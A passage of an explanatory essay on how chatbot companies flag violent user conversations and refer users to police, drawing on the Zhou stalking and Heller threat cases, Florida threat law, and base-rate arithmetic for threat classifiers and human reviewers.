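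Deputies then visited the woman to check that she was safe. They learned that after she blocked Zhou, he had kept contacting her from phone numbers generated by apps, and that she had saved screenshots of the messages. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that detectives compared these anonymous messages with the chats and found details unique to Zhou.

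On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge sentenced him to eight years' probation but withheld adjudication, which means he has no formal felony conviction. He must complete a programme for people who abuse their partners and wear a GPS ankle monitor for the first two years. He may not own weapons or contact the woman.

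This is the best public example of a referral that worked, because it led the police to a woman Zhou really was harassing. It doesn't prove that OpenAI prevented a murder. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. If his messages turned violent as quickly as investigators said, OpenAI also took weeks to act on a plan that had a deadline.

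### Messages to Claude

The third case involves less evidence from outside the chat. According to the arrest report, Carli Heller of Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude at 5:10 am on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the messages and times.

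Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the conversation, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested Heller, 30, at her home without incident. Prosecutors can seek up to 15 years in prison. Marceno, the sheriff who had arrested the ten-year-old, said Heller told deputies that she used Claude like a "diary". Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the case, so the public account comes from the police.

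About 20 hours passed between the two messages, so Heller had not acted immediately as she said she would, which suggests an outburst. But the second message mentioned a new gun, which would make an attack easier if she had it. The reviewer could not check whether the gun existed, and waiting to find out would have been reckless. These facts justified asking the police to look into it, but they don't settle whether she committed a crime.

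### Whether another person could see the words

Heller is charged under a Florida law that makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting. According to TechSpot's paraphrase of the statute, the sender must do so in a way that allows another person to view the threat. That wording does not require the target to see it.

Heller's lawyers could argue that "send, post or transmit" implies communicating with somebody, and that a chatbot is not a person. Prosecutors could answer that she sent her words to a company whose employees can read them, and that one of them did. On that reading, a private document in online storage might also count if the storage company's staff can open it. A paper diary kept in a drawer would fall outside the law on either reading, even if it contained the same words.

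Even if the statute covers Heller's messages, *Counterman* adds its two questions: what the words convey to the recipient and whether the speaker knew how they might come across. Anthropic's reviewer evidently took the messages seriously. But the sheriff's office learned of them only because Anthropic passed them on, so any fear there came from the referral. The "diary" remark also helps Heller on the second question, since a person who believes nobody will read her words can hardly be ignoring a risk that they will frighten a reader. The remark would help her less if prosecutors could show that she knew Anthropic's staff read flagged chats.

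Zhou's case avoided the problem because stalking requires a victim, and his former girlfriend had received and kept the harassing messages. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the case, reports that he had told ChatGPT she did not yet know about some of his threats. Because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether those chats were a crime by themselves. A court might have had to decide that if he had written only to ChatGPT.

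Police don't need a completed crime to check on someone's safety, so a report to them can be right even if a prosecution for the same words would fail.

### From a flag to a referral

According to Huxiu, American law allows a company to disclose a user's data voluntarily in an emergency but doesn't set a safety standard for when it should. Companies therefore set their own thresholds. Anthropic's support pages, which Dellinger quotes, permit disclosure when the company believes there is an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death and that sharing information without delay may prevent it.

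OpenAI has published more of its process. It begins with classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models and software that matches known material. Trained staff then read what these systems flag and can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. In a smaller group of cases, staff investigate further, assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. The company decides whether to call the police only after this investigation. Users can appeal against a ban, but the published process describes no appeal against a referral to the police, and such an appeal would come too late to prevent a police visit.

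As in June 2025, the threshold includes the words "imminent" and "credible", but a conversation can now meet it without the user spelling out a plan. The change makes sense because few people describe a complete plan to a chatbot. It also gives reviewers more discretion and leaves users less sure which conversations could be reported to the police.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced measures that stop short of referring users to the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly, Constantin reports. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even when nothing suggests violent intent. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

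Wrongly ending a chat harms the user far less than a wrongful arrest, so a lower threshold for ending chats is reasonable. But ending a chat might shut out someone who was trying to talk himself out of violence. It also doesn't remove the danger, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker lost one account and used another, and a user cut off from ChatGPT can switch to a different chatbot.

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports, one of them about cyberstalking in Florida.

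The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation, the same gap as in Zhou's file.

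The chatbot company initiates most of these reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative in the following three months. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a weapon, a victim or some other evidence of a plan.

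The reviewers may not be able to keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group faced with millions of messages. One reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

### A hundred attackers among a billion users

An invented example shows why this work is so hard. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A classifier detects 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would make it much better than the threat detectors that researchers have tested. It flags

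100 × 0.99 = 99 planners

and

999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 harmless people.

Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is planning violence. If the company reported every flag, the police would have a million people to investigate and little hope of finding the 99 who are planning violence in time.

Human reviewers therefore have to dismiss nearly all the flags while keeping those that identify planners. Suppose they recognise 90% of the planners they see, or about 89 people. The accuracy of the company's reports then depends almost entirely on how often the reviewers mistake a harmless user for a planner.

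| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers report | Harmless people reported | Planners reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 89 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 89 | 47% |

For even half of the reports to be right, reviewers can wrongly report only about one in every 10,000 harmless cases. Reviewing a million flags at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 full-time staff. If that many flags arrived every month, the company would need about 1,000 reviewers.

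OpenAI's actual total of more than 200 referrals a quarter is closer to the last row than to the others. That doesn't show that 47% of them were right, because a company could make 200 referrals and be right about all of them or none.

To reach that accuracy, reviewers need information that the classifier lacked, such as the previous month's chats or signs that the user has been following someone. Reading the same message more carefully won't be enough, because a line from a grim short story that fools the classifier may fool them as well. The police can get still more information. In Zhou's case, the decisive new evidence was on his former girlfriend's phone, where nobody at OpenAI could have seen it. Referral is in effect another stage of review, with better evidence but much greater harm to anyone it wrongly picks out.

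The example assumes that all the planners discuss violence with the chatbot. If only 30 of the 100 do, no classifier can find more than 30 from their conversations.

The arithmetic is also much more favourable for more common kinds of violence. If 10,000 users were planning to attack a partner or former partner, the same classifier would flag 9,900 of them, and reviewers who recognised 90% of those would report 8,910. If the reviewers also reported one in 1,000 of the harmless people flagged, they would make about 1,000 wrong reports, and 90% of all reports would be right. A company may therefore do better at finding men like Zhou than at finding the next school shooter, even with the same software and staff.

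### Reasons to report more people

The argument for a lower reporting threshold begins with the attack in Tumbler Ridge, in which eight people died. Some OpenAI employees wanted to report the attacker, and a lower threshold would have let them. Unlike a murder, a mistaken referral can usually be put right with an apology.

Therapists face a similar choice. In 1969 a student in California, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that when a patient poses a serious danger to someone, a therapist has to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Huxiu compares the conflict between confidentiality and warning in that case with the one chatbot companies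 now face. It seems odd for a software company to have more freedom than a therapist to keep quiet when a life is at risk.

The comparison is good when a user names a victim, as Zhou did, but weaker when a user makes vague remarks about violence, because there is no particular person to warn. A therapist has also met the patient, can ask questions and knows something of the patient's past, whereas a reviewer may have only a few pages of text from a stranger. Poddar's psychologist did call the police, but that was not enough, so a lower threshold for reporting saves lives only if somebody acts effectively on the report.

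Nobody has the numbers needed to work out how much a lower threshold is worth. Suppose OpenAI tripled its referrals from 200 to 600 a quarter, adding 1,600 a year, and this prevented one attack like Tumbler Ridge every five years. The company would cause 8,000 more police encounters to save eight lives, or 1,000 for each life. Many people would accept that if an encounter meant a polite conversation on the doorstep, but fewer would if 20 of every 1,000 harmless people spent 54 days in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did.

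### Reasons to report fewer

People with violent thoughts sometimes want help to get rid of them. A man frightened by his own anger may tell a chatbot because he is too ashamed to tell a friend. If he thinks the company will call the police, he may tell nobody, and the chatbot cannot calm him down or persuade him to see a doctor. Huxiu raises this worry about self-censorship. The effect is hard to measure, since people who keep quiet leave no record. But OpenAI accepts similar reasoning about suicide. It does not refer suicidal users to the police, and directs them to crisis lines and other support.

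Supporters of a lower threshold reply that murder differs from suicide because it has a victim who never agreed to the risk. They can add that a company could reassure most users by explaining that it reports plans, not feelings. That would help if the company kept to it. OpenAI's flexible criteria make such a promise harder to give, and the uncertainty could have the chilling effect Justice Kagan described.

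Dangerous people also learn to be careful when companies report users to the police. After Zhou's arrest made the news, anyone planning a murder had a reason to use a chatbot that runs on their own computer, where no company reads the messages. The people who still confide in ChatGPT may increasingly be those who have no plan and so see no need to hide. Monitoring can still be useful because angry people are often careless, but it may catch fewer dangerous people while intruding on users' privacy as much as before.

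Sending armed officers to the home of a distressed person who says she has a new gun endangers both her and the officers. Heller's arrest was peaceful, but she now faces a felony charge. WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) describes a Lee County child who says that deputies took him away in handcuffs and charged him with a felony over a joke he had texted to a friend.

In law, a company that reports a user only supplies information and the police decide what to do with it, but the company can roughly foresee what they will do. The same kind of referral may lead to a welfare check in one county and a prosecution in the next. Reviewers who think a user is more likely to need a doctor than jail should be slower to report her where arrest is the usual response, and their report should state what they don't know, including whether any gun she mentioned exists. They should also send the chatbot's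 side of the conversation, which OpenAI could easily have done in the Zhou case and which would have let the officer judge the user's words as part of an exchange.
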